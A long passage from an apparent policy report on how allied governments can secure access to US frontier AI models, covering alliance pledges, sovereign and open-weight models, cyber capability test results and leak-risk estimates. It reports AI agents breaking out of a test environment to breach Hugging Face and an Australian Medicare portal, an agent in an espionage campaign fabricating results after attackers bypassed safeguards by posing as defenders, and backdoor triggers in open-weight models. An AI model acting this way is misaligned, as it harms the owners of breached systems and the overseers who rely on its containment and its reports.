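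RUSI contrasts this secrecy with the EU's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to a model to evaluate it. The Act is published, so developers can read its rules in advance, whereas the American threshold is secret. The comparison is useful for developers but less so for a hospital in an allied country, because neither system gives hospitals a right to use any model.

### The Sydney pledge and the Medicare breach

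Home affairs and security ministers from the Five Eyes countries met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. In their communiqué, they committed to work more closely with industry, including by "enabling timely access to frontier models" for secure innovation and cyber security (Five Country Ministerial, 2026). No other joint text since June comes as close to an American promise of access. But the ministers did not define "timely" or name who would get access, and those who signed do not run the Commerce Department. The pledge gave Britain no grounds to complain when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without British testers six days later.

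The ministers also discussed which features of a model should lead governments to examine it more closely, and compared lessons from each country's AI emergency exercises. The talks could eventually give the five countries a common threshold for closer examination, which would be useful to the other four because the United States wrote the American threshold without them.

When Australia hosted that meeting, its government did not know that in June an AI agent from the American company OpenAI had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

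Australia needed prompt notice of the break-in so that its engineers could close the hole, check what data had left and find out whether anyone else had used the same route. Access to OpenAI's models would not have met that need. This work is urgent in the first hours or days after a break-in, but Australia learned of this one about three months late. Anthropic had promised American agencies quick warning of serious bypasses in exchange for the end of the June controls, but the Sydney communiqué gave Australia nothing comparable.

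The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, though it is less clear how far this covers models that companies are still testing. A simple international rule would require developers who find that their agents have entered a country's systems to tell its national incident-response team within a few days. These teams already exist and know how to handle such reports. Washington would also have less reason to object to this rule than to allied access, because the warning need only describe the victim's own system.

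### Pax Silica and Washington's reasons

Washington has offered allies a different kind of partnership through Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, from minerals to chips. Its stated aim is to give trusted partners access to "the full stack" of AI technology, and as of March it did not yet come with licence requirements (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). This was a clear improvement for India, whose access the 2025 tier system had capped.

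The *Pax Silica Declaration* opens with shared commitments to prosperity, technological progress and economic security, which are hard to enforce. The Commission signed for the EU on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The June order was still in force at the time, and ENISA still had a long wait for access to Mythos despite the signing.

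In November the United States proposed turning Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact and wanted partners to endorse it in San Francisco on 15 November. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to vague definitions, the wording on superintelligence and the risk that the pact would limit their freedom to regulate. A government that joined in the hope of better access to models might therefore give up some control over its own AI rules without any guarantee of supply.

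American officials have given several reasons for keeping discretion over access. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state responsible for Pax Silica, said in June that the United States was taking a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releases so that friends and partners would not be attacked or compromised, according to The National (2026). Caution makes sense if a careless partner could leak a model that criminals would then use against everyone, but that risk does not explain why a partner with good security should wait longer than an American bank.

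The need to act quickly is a stronger reason. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official as saying the administration imposed the June controls after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. Officials who believe they have only hours to contain a dangerous model will not want a treaty that makes them give every ally a week's notice. A fixed guarantee would also cover future models whose abilities nobody knows yet, so a president who promised access to all of them would be taking a real risk.

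Trump himself put more emphasis on competition, telling Axios, "We are leading everybody by a lot," and adding that Europe was losing its way entrepreneurially. Axios says the administration now judges allies by how much they help the United States win the AI race. On that view, a permanent guarantee would give up Washington's ability to keep asking for something in return.

### Proposals for firmer terms

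Writers outside government have proposed stronger arrangements. The most ambitious American-led proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), outlines a public-private partnership in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together. Under a related agreement, only countries whose regulation of frontier AI had passed an international inspection could import advanced chips. The paper argues that a joint project could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than one run by large companies or a single state.

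The nearest existing example is the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which produced the F-35. Eight countries besides the United States helped pay for its development, and their factories make parts for it. This gave them a role that ordinary customers lack, but one they could lose. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey, one of the eight, for buying Russian air-defence missiles. The programme took about fourteen years from the main contract to the first combat-ready squadron. An AI partnership would also have to persuade, pay or compel private companies to share the best models, which they already own.

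The German Marshall Fund prefers a lasting transatlantic dialogue that could grow into a wider coalition. The dialogue would build on the EU plan, the American programmes and a promise in the US–EU trade framework to seek mutual recognition on cyber security. If each side accepted the other's security checks, a German bank that had passed a European inspection might not need a second one to use an American model. This is much easier to agree than a joint laboratory, but an American president could still end the bank's access to the model.

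Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026), in *Access is Not Safety*, want middle powers to proceed without Washington. A small group of countries would pool computing power, energy, data and researchers, share the costs and the main decisions, and admit others later. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) made the same case seven months before the June order. Members would have guaranteed access to the partnership's own models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also argue that access alone gives a country no influence over how developers train and test their models, citing the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Medicare breach supports their point. But they concede that Europe has only about a tenth of America's working AI computing power, and for several years a partnership would probably have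 to guarantee access to weaker models.

A less demanding option is to make the existing system fairer. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what someone refused access can do about it. It wants common standards across developers and governments, partly because a developer that negotiates alone has little power to resist its own government. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. It describes two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at some of this, and neither has become law. It is concerned with abuses of power at home and asks for nothing specific for foreign customers, though they would benefit indirectly because they could at least learn from a published order what Washington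 was worried about.

An exemption for allies, like the one Britain sought in June, would do more. It could let approved users in named countries keep access unless officials had evidence against a particular user. That would address the worry about one badly chosen partner but not a worry about the model itself, and officials could describe the next problem as one with the model.

*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* proposes a commercial bargain instead. Countries would quickly build data centres, offer the capacity to American AI companies and demand "commercial access parity" in return, meaning that any model on sale in the United States would also be on sale to them. Leicht advises dealing with the companies because political quarrels can easily wreck a treaty with Washington. Such a contract might have helped Britain with Mythos 5.1, where the decision was Anthropic's,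 but it would not have helped anyone on 12 June, when Anthropic could not lawfully keep foreign users connected.

| Attempt or proposal | Who decides | Who qualifies | Notice | Remedy | Duties in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 trusted partners | Unsettled | Countries or companies | None agreed | None agreed | Unsettled |
| NATO declaration | Unstated | Unstated | None | None | None |
| EU blueprint | Developers, guided by EU criteria | EU and national bodies, infrastructure operators, security firms, researchers | Early word of access programmes, if developers agree | EU contingency measures | Meeting security criteria |
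| Five Country pledge | Unstated | Unstated | None | None | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers with US officials | Trusted partners; unclear whether foreign governments can be | None for allies | None | Unpublished |
| Pax Silica | Unstated for models | "Trusted partners" | None known | None known | Cooperation on supply chains |
| Allied public-private partnership | United States and allies | Allies, with certified regulation for chip imports | Unspecified | Unspecified | Regulating frontier AI at home |
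| Transatlantic dialogue | Washington and Brussels | Unspecified | Could be negotiated | Could be negotiated | Perhaps recognising each other's security checks |
| Middle-power partnership | Members | Members | Not needed for their own models | A say in decisions | Sharing computing, energy, data and staff |
| RUSI's common standards | Developers and governments, by published criteria | Those who meet the criteria | Unspecified | Recourse after a refusal | Unspecified |
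| Center for American Progress's limits | President, checked by Congress and courts | No rule for allies | Mandatory disclosure | Courts, congressional override | None |
| Exemption for allies | US government | Approved users in named countries | Could be included | Individual review | Vetting and secure logins |
| Data centres for access | AI companies, by contract | Customers in the host country | By contract | Contract claim, no help against an export order | Building data centres |

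### What allies could withhold

Washington would have more reason to accept limits if allies could deny it something. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* argues that European leaders could have sought guaranteed early access before the order but were slow to try. They had something to bargain with, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, including those American AI companies use to train their models. Japan supplies many of the chemicals and tools that chip factories use, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory used with AI processors.

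Allied governments also have some legal power to use this position. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* found that they can generally control some exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment, although they often lack the broader powers the United States has. The Netherlands already requires licences for ASML's most advanced machines and has used this requirement to keep the best ones out of China, largely at Washington's urging.

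Using the same licences against the United States would be slow and expensive. Washington can have a model switched off within hours by sending a letter, but machines that ASML has already delivered would keep printing chips, at least until they needed parts or servicing. ASML would lose sales, and customers in Taiwan and South Korea would suffer along with American ones. Washington could also retaliate, because the light source in ASML's best machines comes from California, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that American export rules already cover some equipment made abroad with American technology.

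The EU's market of about 450 million potential customers gives it another means of pressure. Since August the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or order a risky model off the European market. These powers work well for making developers answer questions but badly for getting access, because the harshest penalty is to take away the model that Europe wants. Developers can also have their models evaluated elsewhere. According to Bertuzzi, OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred Britain's institute, which has no power to regulate them.

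A complete ban on lithography exports is therefore not a credible reply to a model cut-off that lasts eighteen days. Smaller requests are more realistic. Washington has repeatedly asked The Hague to tighten its rules on selling and servicing chip machines in China, and each time the Dutch could ask for something in return, such as two days' warning before a cut-off and prompt notice when an American company's agent breaks into a Dutch system. These would be much smaller concessions for the United States than guaranteed access.

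## National and regional AI models as an alternative

Allies have not yet negotiated a promise they can rely on, so many governments are also paying for AI of their own. A sovereign model is one that a state or group of states can train or run without another state's permission. Governments use the term "sovereign AI" for three kinds of project that differ widely in cost: training a model to match the leading American and Chinese models, training a weaker one, and running an open-weight model that someone else trained.

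### The price of training and running

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a frontier training programme in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and cite projections of one to three billion dollars per model by late 2027. The cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, costs three to five billion dollars, more than any single run, and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. The largest sites are already much bigger. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 550,000 AI chips. A state that built a 100,000-GPU cluster would have to keep buying hardware to keep up with the leading developers, and would need researchers whom those developers pay very highly.

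A weaker model is much cheaper. The French company Mistral trained its Large 4 model in roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). At Woodward and Rogoyski's prices, 4,000 chips would cost $120–200 million. If they last four years, two months of training accounts for $5–8 million of that. Staff, data and failed experiments would add a lot more. Fine-tuning, which means giving an existing open-weight model extra training in a national language or a speciality, costs less than $10 million per model.

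A state can run an open-weight model without training one itself. The cost depends on how many people use the model and can be as low as a few million dollars a year.

### What the programmes have built

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed sovereign AI projects. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by an index co-author writing as consensusdrift, gives the April 2026 total as 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. The August update, covering projects up to June, lists 184 in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

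Most of these projects are small. In CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed government funding, and the ten largest spenders account for about 90%. Few other countries have disclosed more than a few hundred million dollars. These totals overstate what governments have spent, because CNAS had to combine announced plans with money already spent.

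| | Money | Computing power | Models | What still comes from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £2 billion for public computing by 2030; £500 million to back domestic firms | About 21 exaFLOPS of public AI capacity, up from 2 in early 2025 | National open-weight model due in late 2026 | Chips, frontier models |
| EU | Aims to raise €200 billion | Four or five planned sites of about 100,000 chips each | Large 4, from the private company Mistral | Chips |
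| Japan | Second only to the UAE, or close to it | Subsidised domestic clouds | Domestic models meant as a fallback | Chips, much of the supply chain |
| South Korea | Grants of undisclosed size | Up to 1,536 Nvidia chips for its main model | A.X K1 | Chips |
| Canada | C$2 billion from 2024 | A public supercomputer and subsidised private capacity | Models from the private company Cohere | Chips, some data-centre operators |
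| India | About $1.25 billion from 2024 | Subsidised use of tens of thousands of chips | Sarvam and Param2 | Chips, some of the capital |
| UAE | About $148 billion at home and abroad since early 2024 | A planned 5-gigawatt campus | Falcon | Chips, cloud operators, US export conditions |

Britain has the research talent to do more than it is doing. But its main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain's best-known AI laboratory, DeepMind, belongs to Google's parent company. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Britain does not claim in its official documents to be aiming for the frontier.

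The EU's planned sites are larger, but each would have less than a fifth as many chips as Colossus 2 has now. European industry also pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry. Mistral, which developed Europe's strongest model so far, used its own data centres.

South Korea has shown that a middle power can train a large model quickly. A group led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1 from scratch in about four months, and anyone may use, change and redistribute the model. It has 519 billion parameters, nearly a fifth as many as Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The group included Rebellions, a Korean chip designer, but trained the model on Nvidia's chips.

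India has eleven projects in the index, more than any other country. These are mainly intended for use in Indian languages, in areas such as health and education. Canada gave Cohere, a Toronto developer, up to C$240 million towards computing power in a new data centre, which the American company CoreWeave was to run.

Abu Dhabi has gone further in this direction. Its $3.54 billion Sovereign AI Cloud has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, about as many as Mistral used, but the American company Oracle operates it. The emirate's data stays inside its borders, but it might lose the service if Washington ordered Oracle to stop.

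More than three-fifths of the projects in the index disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one. CNAS rightly concludes that a national data centre only moves a country's dependence from one part of the American supply chain to another, but some parts are much easier to cut off than others. The June order stopped a hosted model within hours, whereas a state that operates its own machines would have years to respond to a ban on chip sales.

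### How well open-weight models do at cyber work

The best public evidence on whether a fallback model can do the job is a test of Kimi K3 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which they published on 23 July 2026 as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

In one part, the testers used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and has to turn it into an attack. It earns credit for each stage, from triggering a crash to making the target run code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 scored 32%. The previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage on any flaw, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20.

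The other part was the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. The network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result is better evidence about weakly defended companies than about well-run ones. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying any of this.

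Both tests measured offensive ability. Defenders can often repair a flaw without a working exploit, so Kimi K3's score of zero out of 41 probably overstates its weakness as a defensive tool. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Estimates of how many months open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber work are fairly close together. AISI found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranks it first among open-weight models and six to seven months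 behind closed ones. Epoch AI, the research group that published Barry's estimate, puts the gap in general ability at about four months, so open-weight models seem to trail further in cyber work than overall.

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on AISI's shorter tasks, but Mythos Preview, released only two months after Opus 4.6, was far better at turning flaws into working exploits. The closed models have improved further since the Kimi K3 test. In December, Kovacs reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built (*UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, 2026).

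Mistral's Large 4 is the obvious alternative for a government that does not want a Chinese model. Mistral previewed it on 6 October, gave developers, security specialists and government authorities about three weeks to test it, and released the weights on 29 October. Extra training in those weeks raised its scores in coding and cyber defence, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mistral now claims that Large 4 leads open-weight models in both. Earlier in October, it had claimed only that Large 4 would be the strongest open-weight model outside China, according to *What to know about Mistral's new model* (Euronews, 2026).

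No government institute appears to have published a cyber test of Mistral Large 4, so the available results are the company's own. Goodtech's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the model refuses 96.6% of requests to help with cyberattacks. These refusals won't stop a determined attacker, because anyone with the weights can train them away. They could inconvenience a defence ministry that wants to test its own network by attacking it, though the ministry could also train them away.

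### One government, one very large model

A government that wants to run Kimi K3 for its national cyber security agency would need 1.4 terabytes to hold the model's 2.8 trillion parameters at four bits (half a byte) each.

Eighteen Nvidia H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, would hold Kimi K3's weights. They would have almost no room left for the working memory that each conversation needs, which can be large because the model can take in a million tokens at a time. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips. A careful agency would want a second set in another city, in case of fire or a failed upgrade.

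| Item | Assumptions | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 128 chips at $30,000–50,000 each, replaced after four years | $1.0–1.6 million |
| Electricity | 1.3–1.8 kilowatts per chip, all year, at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.3–0.4 million |
| Staff | Fifteen engineers at $200,000 each | $3.0 million |
| Total | | $4.3–5.0 million |

The hardware and power figures are Woodward and Rogoyski's numbers for a 100,000-chip cluster, scaled down. A small buyer would probably pay more per chip. The electricity price, staffing and four-year life are assumptions. The staffing assumption matters most because the people cost more than the machines.

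The amount of work this buys depends on speed. If one site handled 20,000 tokens a second, counting everything the model reads and writes, it would process about 1.7 billion a day, enough for seventeen runs of the maximum length AISI and CAISI allowed in the network test. AISI paid about $85 for a run of that length on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, so the same volume from a hosted service would cost a little over $500,000 a year. The government would pay eight or nine times as much for a service that nobody abroad can switch off. A faster installation or a second agency sharing the same engineers would narrow that gap.

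Serving every ministry, hospital and power company would take many such installations. Fifty would need 3,200 chips, costing $96–160 million. This fits Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for a national system.

### Whether to train as well

Many governments mainly want assurance that they will keep access to AI. CNAS (2026) wrote in February, four months before the June order, that they were hedging against the chance that Washington would restrict access or use their dependence as leverage. A downloaded model already gives that assurance for as long as it stays useful. Training their own models would also guarantee them a replacement when that model becomes outdated. If the Chinese companies and Mistral stopped releasing weights, only a state or group that could train its own model would have a new one the following year.

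Building a national model also develops skills. A country needs people who can test models, adapt them and notice when they go wrong, and the engineers who trained A.X K1 have learned about model faults that customers never see. Countries may now find it easier to keep such people. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford University's finding that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

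Sensitive data is a good reason for a government to control the model it uses, but not always a reason to train its own. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. According to CNAS, it translated them better than one of Meta's Llama models, even though Apertus is well below the frontier. A tax authority could do something similar with its own code. Either could also start from a foreign open-weight model, as most national model projects do, and run it on its own machines.

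The bargaining argument is weaker, because a trailing model, unlike Galileo, would not obstruct the Pentagon. It might still give governments some leverage over companies. A ministry that can move its work to Large 4 can refuse bad terms from an American supplier, and American developers have an interest in keeping foreign customers because they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. But in June the US government overrode that interest in a single evening.

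Cost is an argument against national and regional models. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a state short of money would almost certainly get more protection today by spending on basic security in critical infrastructure than by spending the same amount on training a model. They are probably right, since most break-ins still exploit basic failings.

National models also lag badly so far. About two-thirds of those that governments have trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. In June, Chatham House expected the next leap in cyber ability to come from the United States or China, and nothing since has contradicted this. Even a country that trains its own model depends on imported chips and on foreign research and data, and Brookings (2026) argues that no country can become fully independent of them.

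That last objection defeats the case for complete independence, which few serious programmes now promise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests talking about partial sovereignty instead and asking which parts a state most needs to control. The German Marshall Fund expects Europe to move its national security data to home-grown systems gradually while its companies keep using American ones. France's domestic intelligence agency announced such a move in June, dropping the American data-analysis company Palantir for a French supplier, ChapsVision.

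For cyber defence, a middle power should first make sure it can run a good open-weight model on machines it operates. No middle power can train a frontier model alone, but training a weaker one makes sense for a state that has the engineers or can share the cost with neighbours.

### Woodward and Rogoyski's mixed strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments combine several measures, so that losing one supplier would leave a state with a weaker tool rather than none. These measures are negotiating guarantees of access, running models domestically, keeping an open-weight fallback, pooling computers with neighbouring countries, training people and continuing to fund basic security.

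They advise organisations to have at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different supplier states, plus an open-weight model running in their own country. An organisation should keep the weights on its own disks, because a download site can close as easily as a hosted service. It should also have enough chips to run the model and regularly practise switching over. Contracts should include notice and time to move, if the supplier agrees. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the US government has told its own national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep control of their systems, so it can hardly object when allies do the same.

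The chips and regular practice with the fallback model are the most valuable parts of this approach. A utility that has never run its checks on the fallback will find, when its usual model is cut off, that its tools do not work with the fallback because they were written for the usual model.

Other parts are harder to carry out. Guarantees of access are first on the list of measures, but no allied government has obtained one. Using suppliers from two different states would mean choosing one American company and one Chinese one. Few allied governments would send details of their networks' weaknesses to a service governed by Chinese law, so most would have two American suppliers, and a single US government order could cover both.

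That means relying mostly on the open-weight fallback, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Running one domestically keeps the data in the country but does not show what the developer put into the model. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular phrase, and testers can search for such a trigger but cannot prove that none exists. A cyber agency could therefore receive a patch that quietly opens a new hole. The agency can reduce this risk by cutting the model off from the internet, limiting what it can change, and having a person or a different model check each patch. These measures take staff, and Moonshot itself warns that its Kimi K3 model may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous.

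The future supply of Chinese open-weight models is also uncertain. TechInformed notes that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, so others can run the model on their own infrastructure. Moonshot might put a stricter licence on its next model or not release the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that Beijing could change its mind about open releases if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. A government would keep the copy it had, but that copy would fall further behind with every new closed model.

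The US government could also interfere. In July 2026, after reports that it was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Mistral published a joint statement supporting open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

A limit on Chinese models that applied only inside the United States would not cover a copy running in Warsaw. It could still stop American cloud companies from hosting the model for Polish customers, and the United States could make a similar limit a condition of selling chips to allies. The UAE has accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American hardware. An ally that gave up Chinese models on similar terms would get the hardware to run a fallback model but lose the best one available to it.

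European weights avoid most of these problems, which is the best argument for European governments to fund part of Mistral's work or buy from it early. But Mistral is one company, and it also released Large 4 under its own licence. If another company bought Mistral, or if Mistral sold its next model only as a hosted service, allied governments would again have to choose between Chinese and American models.

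## Whether wider access helps defenders more than attackers

Allied governments want frontier models because they expect the models to make them safer, while suppliers worry that each new user gives attackers another way to reach the same model. Both can be right, and which effect is larger depends mostly on how a state gets access and whether it can fix the vulnerabilities the model finds.

### What attackers can now do

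In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published test results that Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. The best public models completed more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, at about £65 per attempt, though none finished it. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had made almost no progress. The newer models did badly at reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and a team watching the network could have spotted them fairly easily.

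Later models have overtaken those results. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported a February estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its previous estimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network. AISI had planted a weak path for models to find in its earlier networks, but left none in Zero Energy, which has much stronger security. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, typically in 15.4 hours and for $168. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished but needed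 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. There was also no security team watching, and a team that read its alerts would have had fifteen hours to notice the intruder. Still, the December result makes it hard to maintain Woodward and Rogoyski's August claim that AI did not yet create a way in where basic security was sound.

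### The case for restriction

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Two months later it disclosed the campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributing it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group's operators built software to direct the agent and told it that it was doing defensive security testing. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, which included scouting networks, exploiting flaws, collecting passwords, moving between machines and sorting the stolen data. People stepped in at a few decision points. A small number of the break-ins succeeded.

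The attackers got past the model's safeguards by claiming to be defenders. Approved partners describe themselves the same way, so a supplier that approves two hundred organisations has to judge that claim two hundred times. But the group did not need a partner programme, because the agent was sold to the public. Anthropic could also see what the group was doing and stop it, because the model ran on a service it controlled. The agent exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work. Newer models are much more capable, so the next group may have less checking to do.

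Attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6% of discovered flaws, according to Just Security, and writing a working attack has taken experts a lot of time. Because Mythos does much of that work, a stolen login to the model is worth more to an attacker than a stolen list of flaws.

Besides theft and misuse, Hurel and colleagues warn that outsiders might tamper with a model, expose it by accident or copy it through its answers (distillation). In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is a weak reason to keep out a foreign water company, because an account with a few dozen named users would stand out if it asked the millions of unrelated questions that copying requires.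 A company that wants to distill a model can hide much more easily among a public model's ordinary customers. Partners pose a real distillation risk mainly where the supplier does not monitor how much each account uses.

New users can also do harm by accident. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term danger comes from how organisations deploy and contain models. In July, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. A ministry with less experience could make the same mistake while using an agent to test its own network.

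### The case for sharing

Computers in different countries run the same software, so a weakness in one country can hurt users in another. Woodward and Rogoyski describe attackers "poisoning" open-source projects with malicious code, which AI agents then unwittingly carry into other projects. If a maintainer in a country without frontier models misses the first infection, users in other countries are exposed too. Damage can also spread through financial links. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund found that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017, and warned that attacks on financial institutions could threaten financial stability.

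An excluded state becomes less safe as attackers improve, even if its own defenses don't change. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after a ransomware campaign against its government, well before attackers had today's AI tools. The NCSC assessed in 2025 that only highly capable states would soon be able to use AI fully in advanced operations, and that most other groups would adapt commercial and open-source models. Excluded states would therefore face many more attackers with middling tools, as well as a few with excellent ones.

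Political scientists have long argued about whether cyberspace favours attackers, who need only one way in. Rebecca Slayton argued in 2017 that the balance depends on what it costs each side to build and manage a capable organisation, and that these costs fall unevenly. In 2025, Murphy and Stone applied a similar idea to AI and "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old systems on small budgets and cannot adopt AI defences, though their attackers have AI. Woodward and Rogoyski extend the term to countries cut off by another state's export decision. Looking at each defender's capacity seems more useful than asking whether AI favours attack in general, since the same model can help a well-staffed bank and leave a rural hospital worse off.

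Defenders with access to AI have had some clear successes. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, that only attackers knew about, and the maintainers patched it before anyone exploited it. IBM's annual study found that organisations making extensive use of AI and automation in security saved more than two million dollars per breach on average. The tools may not account for all of that saving, because companies that buy them probably spend more on security generally.

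Advocates of sharing also argue that adversaries will get similar tools anyway. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, write that preventing access to what AI can offer "seems impossible at the moment". They note that people can get round safeguards, that open models are close behind and that the United States cannot control what other countries release. The US government tried something similar in the 1990s, when it treated strong encryption as a munition. Researchers published the methods, programmers shared the code, and the government had largely given up by 2000.

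A hosted model is harder to copy than an encryption program, so restricting access can delay its spread for longer than restrictions on encryption did. Open-weight models trail the leading models in cyber work by four to seven months, which AISI calls "preparation time" for defenders. If that lag holds, anyone may be able to download a model in the first half of 2027 that can beat Zero Energy. AISI cautions that open-weight developers may take longer to match the recent jumps.

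But only defenders who have the restricted model can prepare with it. An allied bank without access during those months will face attackers at the end of them with the same unpatched software. The argument for delay therefore supports keeping a model from the public and from adversaries, but gives little reason to keep it from an ally that would use the time to prepare.

### What more users do to the risk of a leak

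If each organisation with access has a 1% chance each year of letting an outsider use the model, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among *n* organisations in a given year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 39% for 50 organisations and about 87% for 200, which are roughly the sizes of Glasswing before and after June 2026. The 1% is only an illustration, since no developer has published a real rate.

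An average risk doesn't show which organisations are most likely to leak. If 45 of the 50 organisations each have a 0.5% risk of a leak and five careless ones each have a 5% risk, the chance of at least one leak is about 38%. Removing the five careless organisations cuts it to about 20%.

Leaks are also unlikely to be independent. The unauthorised use of Mythos came through a vendor, and a contractor who works for thirty members could expose them all. Such shared weaknesses make a year without any leak more likely than the formula suggests, but they also make it more likely that many members are exposed in the same year.

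The bigger problem with counting leaks is that some last much longer than others. A supplier can close a stolen login, but it cannot recall stolen weights, so the thief keeps the advantage until open-weight models catch up. Suppose open-weight models take six months to catch up and theft is equally likely at any point in that period. Stolen weights would then give a thief an advantage for 13 weeks on average, compared with two weeks for a stolen login if the supplier takes that long to notice and close it.

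| Who has the model | Chance of a leak in a year | Chance of a leak in the first six months | Average weeks of illicit use in those six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hosted users | 39% | 22% | 0.5 |
| 200 hosted users | 87% | 63% | 2 |
| 50 holders of the weights | 39% | 22% | 3.25 |
| 200 holders of the weights | 87% | 63% | 13 |

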